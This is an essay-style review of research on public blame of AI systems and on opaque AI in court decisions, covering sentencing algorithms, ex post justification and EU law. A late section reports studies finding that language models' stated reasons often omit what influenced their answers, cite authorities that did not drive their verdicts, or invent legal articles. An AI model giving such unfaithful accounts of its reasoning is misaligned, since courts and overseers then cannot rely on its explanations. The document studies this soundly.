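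Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, found a similar mixture when they asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was either an experienced human or an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". On a seven-point scale, participants rated the AI's moral responsibility above the midpoint overall and in the United States and Germany, while the Japanese average did not differ reliably from the midpoint. Participants in every country rated the human pilot as more responsible than the AI. They also held the commander more responsible when he had sent the AI, so some of the responsibility they withheld from the AI went to him.

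Japanese participants clearly held the commander responsible whether the pilot was a human or an AI, whereas Americans and Germans clearly did so only when the pilot was an AI. This slightly resembles the Chinese-language reporters' attention to circumstances, but the differences between the countries were small. As Kneer and Christen point out, all three countries are rich, industrialised democracies, so differences across a wider range of cultures may be much larger.

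They offer two explanations for why people are willing to blame the AI. People may believe that it has malicious intentions, or they may talk about its intentions as a convenient shortcut without believing it has any. The second explanation would be consistent with Brożek's doubts about how far such attitudes go. Both experiments also described a machine that made its own decisions, which encouraged people to treat it as an agent.

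### Minds without feelings

Real chatbots do not come with such a description. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults in the summer of 2024 what they thought ChatGPT was capable of. About 57 per cent saw at least some possibility that it had conscious experience, but ratings were generally low, with a median of 6 on a scale from 1 to 100.

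The participants also rated twenty capacities, giving ChatGPT an average of 59 for abilities such as planning, reasoning and deciding, but only 12 for feelings such as fear, guilt and resentment. The University of Waterloo's account of an earlier survey describes planning, intentional action and self-control as essential to moral responsibility. On that view, people already credit ChatGPT with much of what responsibility requires, but not with the emotions Brożek and Janik insist on.

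Mr Y's friends withdraw their sympathy and their blame together. Psychologists treat the two separately. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, distinguishes moral agents, which can do wrong, from moral patients, which can be wronged. A person who thinks a machine plans but does not feel has a reason to withhold sympathy from it, but may still blame it for what it planned.

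### From blame to liability

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) distinguished the wish to punish a machine from the belief that punishing it would achieve anything. They gave 3,315 Americans a story in which a human, an AI program or a robot did something wrong in medicine or war. On a four-point scale starting at 0, participants rated the machines' responsibility at 1.48 on average and the punishment they deserved at 1.42, compared with 2.34 and 2.41 for humans. They rated the machines' awareness of what they had done at 0.54, compared with 1.92 for humans.

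On average, the participants did not think that punishing a machine would deter it or satisfy the demand for retribution, though they thought it could learn from its mistakes. They also opposed letting machines own assets or have physical independence. Yet a machine needs assets to pay compensation, and a court cannot take away its liberty if it has no physical independence.

Lima and colleagues cite Brożek and Janik's warning that law too far from everyday ideas of responsibility will remain law in books. Their own results complicate this warning. Existing law departs from many people's wish to punish machines. But if a parliament made machines liable, it would have to give them property or arrange for someone else to pay, and most of the same people would object to machines owning property. So public opinion may well obstruct legal agency for machines, as Brożek and Jakubiec predicted,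 but for a different reason, which is that people can see a machine as blameworthy and still not want it to own anything it could pay with.

A study of mock jurors shows what may happen to such blame when the law does not recognise it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught 199 Americans simplified legal tests of fault, including whether a party had shown reasonable care. Each participant judged two cases from a set of four that included a voice-cloning scam and the deletion of a company's data, and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI system.

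Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One participant assigned it 65 per cent for deleting important data without asking anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35 per cent but added that the AI could delete the files only if the company's settings allowed it.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user rather than the company. Part of this is to be expected, because everyone's share rises if the remaining parties keep the same proportions. But in 26 of the 95 judgments where that comparison was possible, the victim or the user received more than a proportional share.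 One participant had blamed the victim for 10 per cent, the company for 40, the user for 35 and the AI for 15. Without the AI, the company's share fell to 30 per cent, while the victim's rose to 25 and the user's to 45. A larger share could cost a real victim money, since American courts commonly reduce compensation by the victim's share of fault, and under some rules refuse it altogether.

Most participants never blamed the AI, as Brożek and Jakubiec would expect. But more than a third did after learning what legal fault means, so the idea of a machine at fault is not incomprehensible the way a criminal code about blood pressure in the brain would be. These people were dividing up fault for an accident and nobody asked them who should pay, so the experiment does not show that they wanted the machine to be a defendant.

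Blame was also only weakly related to perceived minds. The fault that participants assigned to the AI correlated at 0.12 with their ratings of AI's capacity to plan and control itself, and at 0.11 with their ratings of its capacity to feel. Neither correlation differed reliably from zero. This is hard to reconcile with Brożek and Jakubiec's claim that people always ascribe responsibility through their everyday understanding of agency. However, the ratings concerned AI systems that participants used in daily life, not the ones in the cases. In the story about Jarvis, blame depended heavily on what the robot knew. People may therefore judge each machine by what they learn about it, without having a settled view of machine minds in general.

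### Can everyday concepts change?

Brożek's statements on this have shifted. In 2017, he and Jakubiec thought the necessary change was far off but conceivable, since people had once treated even rivers and volcanoes as actors. In 2019, he and Janik wrote that recognition depends partly on the machines, because people would accept them more readily as they became more human-like. In a 2023 paper on opaque AI in legal decisions, Brożek, Michał Furman, Jakubiec and Bartłomiej Kucharzyk described the change as difficult or even impossible to imagine.

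The experiments give little support to that last position on blame, since a substantial minority of people already blame machines. They give it more support on feelings, since most people still think ChatGPT has almost none.

There is less evidence about the direction of change. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, Americans who are more familiar with AI systems ascribe more consciousness to them, the reverse of what Brożek and Jakubiec inferred from children and robots. Yet 33 per cent of people denied ChatGPT any consciousness in an earlier survey, and 43 per cent did so when Colombatto and colleagues asked again thirteen months later. The later participants also did a quiz with advice they believed came from ChatGPT, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they show no sign of a steady move towards seeing chatbots as conscious.

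The 2019 prediction about human-like machines is easier to test. Lima and colleagues mention a study by Michael Laakasuo and others in which people judged the moral choices of a human-looking robot more harshly than those of humans or machine-like robots. Looking human did not make the robot more welcome, but participants still judged its choices morally, which is at least part of recognizing it as a moral agent.

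## Should courts reject AI decisions whose workings they cannot follow?

A court could rely on a machine's decision without treating the machine as an agent. The usual objection is the black box problem, the worry that nobody can tell how or why an AI system reached a decision. In *The black box problem revisited*, Brożek, Furman, Jakubiec and Kucharzyk (2023) argue that this objection mixes four separate worries, about opacity, strangeness, unpredictability and justification. They dismiss the worries about opacity and justification. They think strangeness and unpredictability are real problems, but that a court may still accept a decision that comes with a good legal justification.

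### Opacity and the judge's mind

Their example is an algorithm that recommends sentences for repeat offenders. It compares an offender's life and crimes with a database too large for anyone to read, and produces a recommendation in seconds. Its designers know that it looks for patterns, but not which pattern led to this recommendation. It might have found that highly intelligent offenders without steady work reoffend more often, and recommended a longer sentence for that reason.

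Brożek and colleagues argue that a judge's decisions are no easier to follow than an algorithm's, because most human decisions arise unconsciously. Psychologists are still trying to find out how minds detect patterns, whereas engineers already know how their algorithms do it. Nobody rejects a judge's decision because the human brain is obscure, so opacity cannot be the real reason for rejecting an algorithm's.

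They cite experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, which Young (2022) describes in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*. Online participants read about a human expert or an algorithm that assessed a defendant's risk of reoffending, looked for disease in an MRI scan or chose a job candidate from a video interview. In all three scenarios, people thought they understood the human's process better than the algorithm's. Other participants first had to explain how the decision would be made, which tends to make people more realistic about how much they understand. Their ratings of their own understanding fell for both, but more for the human, and in some cases the gap disappeared.

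The experimenters think people project their own way of deciding onto others. When participants considered how they differed from a radiologist, they felt they understood the radiologist less, but the same exercise did not change their ratings of an algorithm. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar illusion about doctors' decisions.

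These studies measure how well people think they understand a decision. They show that people overestimate how well they understand experts, but not that experts and algorithms are equally hard to understand.

The comparison also overlooks that a defendant sentenced to seven years wants to know why it was seven and not five, which a description of machine learning won't tell him. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity, where experts cannot say how the data produced the system's internal settings, and inference opacity, where they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. Large neural networks can have both, so engineers may know the learning procedure well and still know little about what the system learned.

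Brożek and colleagues admit that nobody can name the pattern behind an AI's verdict. They would give the people affected a simplified description of the algorithm. They also think a court owes a defendant good reasons for the sentence, whether or not those reasons describe how the court reached it. In one respect a machine is easier to examine than a judge, because an investigator can change one fact in the file and run the case again.

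### Strangeness and surprise

If judges are opaque too, opacity can't explain why people distrust algorithms more. Brożek and colleagues attribute the difference to folk psychology, which makes other people's decisions look transparent. An algorithm that decides a case seems to do what only a person can do. People got used to steam engines and mobile phones, which didn't appear to make decisions.

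They accept that folk psychology could change, but think that part of it is inborn, since people spontaneously distinguish physical causes from intentional ones. They also think that anyone who knows a "soulless" algorithm produced a verdict will find it hard to see intention there. They therefore expect such verdicts to keep seeming strange. This is less certain because many people are willing to blame machines.

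Unpredictability is a separate worry from not being able to follow how a system works. Nobody would question an absurdly complicated system for adding two numbers between 1 and 100 if it had been right several million times, because its answers are the expected ones. People look for certainty, and an unexpected result makes them uneasy whether a human or a machine produced it. Yet people build machine learning systems to find what humans miss, so the most valuable results will often be surprising. Brożek and colleagues consider this a real tension, but think people can accept even a surprising decision if they know roughly how the algorithm works and the decision is justified.

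This explanation treats the wish for predictability as a feature of human psychology, but predictability also serves a legal purpose. People sign contracts and settle disputes according to what they expect courts to do. An unexpected ruling can upset plans made in good faith, however well the court defends it, whereas an unexpected diagnosis helps the patient if it proves correct. Courts do sometimes surprise people, as the House of Lords did in *Donoghue v Stevenson*, but the reasons published in that case helped people predict the next one.

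### A system with two modules

On the traditional view, which Brożek and colleagues associate with Kant, a decision is rational because conscious deliberation precedes it. An algorithm whose steps nobody can retrace fails this test, but so do most judges if they decide by intuition and find their arguments later. Brożek and colleagues therefore accept ex post justification, in which reasons found afterwards can support a decision regardless of how it was made.

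They sketch a computer system on this model. An "intuitive" module uses machine learning to connect types of legal problem with the decisions courts have made. A "rational" module uses formal logic, such as one whose rules allow exceptions. Researchers usually use such logic to derive a decision from the rules, but this module receives the decision and works backwards to find legal grounds for it. This follows the "analysis" of the ancient Greek geometers, who assumed what they wanted to prove and traced it back to something already known.

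A feedback loop connects the modules. In the simplest form, the rational module vetoes any proposal it cannot justify, and the intuitive module must propose something else. In a more constructive form, the modules pass a proposal back and forth and adjust it until it can be defended.

A sentencing case with an invented law and numbers shows how this could work. Burglary carries one to six years in prison, or up to nine if the burglar left prison less than five years earlier. The defendant has a previous conviction for burglary.

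1. The intuitive module compares him with 20,000 past burglars and proposes seven years.
2. The rational module works backwards. Seven years exceeds the ordinary maximum, so the sentence needs the rule on recent release. That rule requires a release within the last five years, but the file shows that he left prison six years before the burglary. The justification fails.
3. The rational module returns the proposal with a new limit of six years. The intuitive module sets aside the burglars sentenced under the higher maximum and proposes five years.
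4. Five years is within the range. The law lets the court count his earlier conviction and careful planning against him, and the return of some stolen goods in his favour. The justification succeeds, and the system issues the sentence with these reasons.

The loop has caught a real legal error, but it has not proved that the sentence must be five years. A geometer who traces a theorem back to known truths can usually reverse the steps to prove the theorem. The reasons in step 4 show only that five years is lawful, and they would support a sentence of four or five and a half years equally well. The choice of five still comes from the pattern that nobody can see.

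### What a justification can hide

Suppose the intuitive module raised the sentence from four years to five because the defendant lives in a district where past judges were harsh. The loop would not detect this, since both sentences are defensible. Someone would have to change the address in the file and run the case again to see whether the sentence fell.

Brożek and colleagues can answer that a judge may conceal a prejudice in the same way. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, defend a similar position for administrative decisions. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that administrative law is concerned with the reasons an official actually considered, and that people can state such reasons and answer questions about them. Slosser and Olsen reply that the law requires the institution's justification, which may have nothing to do with an official's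 private motives.

This works when the only question is whether the law permits the result. It works much less well when someone alleges discrimination, because the court then needs to know which factors led to the result. Judges can also hide their motives, which is a reason to look for bias in their decisions as well as in those made by machines.

Other critics think that how a judgment is reached matters even if the result is right. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that society accepts judicial opinions because they represent a principled path from legal sources to a conclusion. They think persuasive legal prose from a language model shows only that such prose can exist without legal reasoning. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Afrouzi objects even to an AI that accurately predicts a good judge's rulings, because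 it would rely on correlations such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Both objections assume the view of justification that Brożek rejects, and they are harder to defend if judges themselves start from a hunch.

### Judges have to live with their reasons

Peters makes a better objection in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022). He agrees that people often invent reasons after deciding, but points out that giving a reason also changes what they do next. In one experiment he describes, researchers misled participants into thinking they had endorsed the opposite of their real view on a policy. Many did not notice, and the new attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

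A judge who writes that a burglar's careful planning justified an extra year in prison will feel some pressure to treat the next careful burglar the same way, and colleagues may object if she doesn't. According to Peters, AI explanation systems don't have this effect, because they describe a decision without changing the system that made it.

The feedback loop partly addresses his objection, since the rational module can make the intuitive one change its proposal, but only in the case at hand. To have the same effect as a judge's commitment, the system would have to store each accepted justification and apply it to later cases. Peters warns that constraining a complex system in this way could reduce the accuracy that made people want it. Courts might still accept that loss for the sake of consistency.

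Judges also answer to courts of appeal, but these mostly review written reasons and could review a machine's reasons too, so this difference is smaller than it appears. Shared psychology matters more, because lawyers have long experience of tired, impatient and sympathetic judges and know roughly what mistakes to expect. A machine may fail in ways nobody thinks to check, and if every court uses the same machine, they will all make the same mistakes.

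### Do language models give their real reasons?

The rational module in the 2023 paper uses logic. Today's language models produce both a verdict and the reasons for it. Later studies have tested whether those reasons match what led to the verdict.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which hints inserted into questions influenced models' answers, but the models often left them out of their stated reasoning. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests whether models' verdicts depend on the legal authority they cite. It asked seven openly available models to decide cases and name the governing authority, then replaced that authority with an unrelated one and kept the facts the same. The models named the correct authority in 67 to 100 per cent of their answers. Yet when the authority changed, the verdict changed in only 30 to 77 per cent of cases from the European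 Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, and in at most 22 per cent on CaseHOLD, another legal benchmark. Larger models did no better, though even the largest, with 70 billion parameters, was small compared with the leading commercial systems.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In the study, some models predicted how others would behave, with and without seeing the others' explanations of their own decisions. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This suggests that the explanations contain information about how a model decides, but leave out a great deal.

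Brożek and colleagues hold that a reason can justify a decision well even if it did not produce that decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly treats a plausible rationale as useful for some purposes but not as an account of what drove the decision. Problems arise when readers confuse a justification with an explanation. If a model would have reached the same verdict under an irrelevant statute, an appeal court cannot use the model's citation to predict how it will decide the next case.

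Working backwards from a decision to its justification can also make the decisions worse. *JPO* (2026) trained a model to predict criminal sentences, using rationales that a second, "teacher" model had written with access to the correct judgment. By default, the teacher started from the judgment and worked backwards to an explanation. Making the teacher reason forwards from the facts improved the trained model's predictions, and the trained model also responded more reliably when lawyers changed a decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs. This counts against teaching the intuitive module with the justifications that the rational module finds, but not against a rational module that only checks proposals.

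### No worse than a judge?

Brożek and colleagues conclude that the law need not demand more explanation from AI than from human decision-makers, "at least when black boxes perform no worse than humans".

Three models failed this test in Poland in 2025. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave them the qualifying exam of the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, the best of them, answered about three quarters of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The models also had to write a judgment, with a pass mark of 50 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8, and none earned any points for its use of legal provisions.

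The examiners found Claude's ruling (the intuition, in the 2023 paper's terms) largely correct, but its reasoning (the justification) contradicted itself and cited articles that do not exist. Karp and colleagues also had language models grade the judgments, and the models' marks often differed from the committee's, so a second language model would have been an unreliable substitute for the rational module.

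Much stronger models have since replaced all three. In August 2026 Lawfare reported that the best model scored nearly 89 per cent on LegalBench, a wide-ranging set of legal tasks. It also described a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to common hypothetical questions over other professors' answers. The Polish result is out of date, but these tests do not directly replace it because they did not require a full judgment on a disputed case file.

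Better scores don't settle what counts as performing well. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetically they presented the defendant and whether the lower court's decision fit precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done. Changing its instructions did not make it behave like the judges.

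Eric Posner described another experiment in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* AI models and human judges had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The models made no mistakes, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong. Posner still doubts that the models are better judges, because law students are rigid too and nobody wants them as judges. In a close case, he would prefer "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

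GPT-4o did better than the judges if sympathy is an error, but worse if it is part of good judging. Until somebody decides which it is, the condition that Brożek and colleagues set can't be applied. Forecasts of reoffending are easier to check because they can be compared with later arrests. No later event can show that five years was the right sentence, and measuring a machine by its agreement with past judges would reward it for copying their mistakes, including their tendency to be swayed by irrelevant numbers.

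### Simple models and secret ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) recommends in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts avoid the problem by using models that people can read from the start. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending about as accurately.

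Rudin also distrusts explanations of a black box that come from a second model. Such an explanation can match most of the black box's predictions and still give the wrong cause. For instance, because criminal history correlates with race in American data, an explanation might attribute a prediction to race when the program never used it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports her proposal that anyone who wants to use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives should first prove that no readable model is about as accurate.

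Brożek and colleagues reply that this replaces one demand with a stricter one, and that the law should not require more of machines than of people. They also say that their rational module is meant to find justifications, not explanations, so by their standard it does not fail if it describes the black box inaccurately. But they do not answer Rudin's point about accuracy. If three readable rules predict as accurately as COMPAS, a court gains nothing by accepting the opacity, even if its judges are opaque too. Their case is stronger where no simple model is as accurate as the opaque one. Rudin's evidence mostly concerns data already arranged in meaningful categories, unlike a case file full of witness statements.

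They also want the criteria for a good explanation to be more psychological than technical, such as whether it produces understanding and trust. Research on illusions of understanding suggests that this is risky. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed an explanation was available, even if they never read it, and that this could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A court could therefore satisfy such people by linking to an explanation that nobody reads.

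COMPAS is also a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Andrzej Porębski, also at the Jagiellonian University, calls this an institutional black box. Porębski (2024), in *Institutional black boxes pose an even greater risk than algorithmic ones*, argues that secrecy is the greater danger in courts because it can make even the simplest model impossible to inspect. The comparison with a judge's mind does not help here, because a company can publish its program, unlike the contents of a judge's brain.

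Secrecy also hides ordinary mistakes. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, more than half of all COMPAS forms contain an error. A rational module that read the same form would build its justification on the same error. Developers often defend secrecy by saying that it stops people from cheating the system, but the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* argues that this is seldom a real danger, since someone who improves a long payment history to get a loan has become a better borrower. The simplified description that Brożek and colleagues promise the people affected would require at least some disclosure.

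### What EU law requires

EU law generally requires courts and public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. Brożek and colleagues note that the reasons in a judgment include the facts, the legal provisions and a response to the parties' arguments. A rational module that worked well could supply all of these.

Data protection law adds a duty to explain certain automated decisions. *Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals* points out that the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 gives little detail on what such an explanation must contain. The EU's Court of Justice was more specific in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula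 would not be enough, and a company that claims trade secrets must let a court or regulator weigh them against the customer's rights.

The regulation does not cover criminal sentencing, but the AI Act of 2024 classes systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law as high-risk. It provides a right to a clear explanation of such a system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Under its preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. The two-module system could therefore advise a European judge, but its ex post justification would not meet the 2025 ruling's standard, because legal grounds found afterwards need not reflect the procedure actually applied.
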